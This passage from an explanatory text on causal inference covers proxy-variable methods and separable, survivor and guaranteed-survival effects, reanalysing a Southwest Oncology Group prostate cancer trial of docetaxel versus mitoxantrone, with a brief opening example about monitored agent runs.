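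Suppose the agent writes a plan before the evaluator assigns the monitor. Whether the plan names the right files predicts the quality of the code but doesn't interest the monitor. Whether the plan uses only ordinary commands matters to the monitor but not to the code. Among the 400 unmonitored hard runs that finish, the counts might be:

| Plan uses only ordinary commands | Finished runs | Plan names the right files | Passed |
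|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 200 | 88 (44%) | 84 (42%) |
| No | 200 | 52 (26%) | 66 (33%) |

The share of plans that name the right files differs by 18 points between the rows, and the pass rate differs by 9, so each point of the share corresponds to half a point of the pass rate. Suppose that 60% of the plans name the right files among the 150 monitored hard runs that finish. That is 16 points above the share in the upper row, so the predicted pass rate with halting alone is 42 + 8 = 50%, the true value. Park and colleagues call the function that links the proxy to the outcome a confounding bridge function.

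Treating the files as an ordinary covariate would give only 41%, because a plan is a noisy sign of confusion. The proxy method corrects for this noise, but it requires each proxy to have at least as many categories as the hidden cause. These two proxies would not be enough if confusion had three levels. The conditions that keep each proxy unrelated to the other event also involve an unobserved variable.

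### The prostate cancer trial

Researchers have applied all of these ideas to one trial, which the Southwest Oncology Group ran between 1999 and 2003. It randomly assigned men with advanced prostate cancer to docetaxel with estramustine or to mitoxantrone with prednisone. The dataset covers 487 men aged 47 to 88, 258 in the docetaxel arm and 229 in the mitoxantrone arm. After a year, 79% of the docetaxel arm and 72% of the mitoxantrone arm were alive, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% interval −1 to 15).

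Stensrud and colleagues treat docetaxel and mitoxantrone as the two settings of the survival component, since both attack the cancer. They treat estramustine and prednisone as the two settings of the outcome component. Doctors don't give these two drugs to prolong life, but both can relieve pain or cause side effects. This makes partial isolation plausible, though the trial's design doesn't guarantee it. The covariates were age, race, prognosis, bone pain, performance status and whether the cancer had progressed during the trial.

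The outcome was the change in quality of life over the year. Among survivors, quality of life fell by an average of 4.4 points with docetaxel and estramustine and 9.1 points with mitoxantrone and prednisone. This 4.7-point difference is between different groups of survivors. The CSE instead depends on how patients who would survive on docetaxel would fare with prednisone in place of estramustine, a combination nobody in the trial received.

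| Estimator | Mean change, docetaxel with prednisone | Estramustine minus prednisone | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | −6.1 | +1.7 | −5.1 to 8.1 |
| Weighting | −5.5 | +1.1 | −5.6 to 6.6 |
| Doubly robust | −5.6 | +1.2 | −5.1 to 8.4 |

The differences in the table come from subtracting the reported means. The paper prints them as −1.7, −1.1 and −1.7, which matches neither the means nor the direction of the intervals. Whichever direction is correct, the trial gives no clear evidence that replacing estramustine would improve quality of life. The three estimators agree, which is mildly reassuring about the models but not about hidden causes, since all three use the same covariates.

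Park and colleagues reanalyzed the trial to allow for a hidden cause, using baseline quality of life as the proxy for the outcome and age as the proxy for survival. Their estimate for estramustine minus prednisone was +0.68 (−3.21 to 4.57) when they assumed no hidden cause and +1.91 (−2.40 to 6.22) when they allowed for one. The conclusion didn't change, but the estimate rose by 1.23, which is more than its original size.

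Zhao and colleagues used the same split but held the survival component at mitoxantrone, so their CSE of 1.19 applies to patients who would survive on that drug. They also estimated effects across all patients. Positive numbers favor the docetaxel arm's treatment or, in the last column, its outcome component.

| Summary of quality of life | While alive | Guaranteed survival | Marginal separable effect |
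|---|---|---|---|
| Last score | +0.91 (−4.22 to 6.33) | +4.28 (−3.17 to 9.13) | +0.68 (−3.87 to 6.02) |
| Average score | +0.40 (−2.41 to 2.85) | +1.47 (−2.41 to 3.62) | −0.66 (−3.21 to 1.44) |
| Area under the curve | +1.05 (−1.92 to 3.72) | +1.67 (−2.33 to 3.74) | −0.54 (−3.29 to 1.71) |

Measured by the last score during guaranteed survival, the estimated benefit of the docetaxel combination is just short of the 5 points that researchers often treat as meaningful to patients. Measured by the average score, the benefit is small, and the separable effect has the opposite sign. The SACE favored mitoxantrone with prednisone after three months, but docetaxel with estramustine after six months and a year. All of these intervals include zero, so although the estimates favor different treatments, they don't establish a benefit for either.

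The results for added survival differ more. Docetaxel with estramustine extended life within the first year by an estimated 0.05 years, or about 0.6 months. Quality of life during that extra time was below its starting level by a cumulative 0.62 score-years (one score-year is one point lasting a year), with an interval from a loss of 1.39 to a gain of 2.13. Switching only the survival component from mitoxantrone to docetaxel, with estramustine held fixed, gave a gain of 1.60 score-years (0.69 to 2.70). This gain can include benefits from slower cancer progression before the extra time begins. It is the clearest result in the analysis, but it depends on splitting the treatment into separate components, which the trial never did.

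The SACE and guaranteed-survival estimates also rely on monotonicity. Stensrud and colleagues don't believe it holds in this trial, because tumors differ in how they respond to docetaxel and mitoxantrone.

Missing data may matter as much as any of these choices. At one year, 119 people had died, and 216 of the 368 survivors had no quality-of-life score. Stensrud and colleagues treated the missing scores as censoring and adjusted for it, while the other two teams imputed them by different methods. Park and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they excluded survivors without a score.
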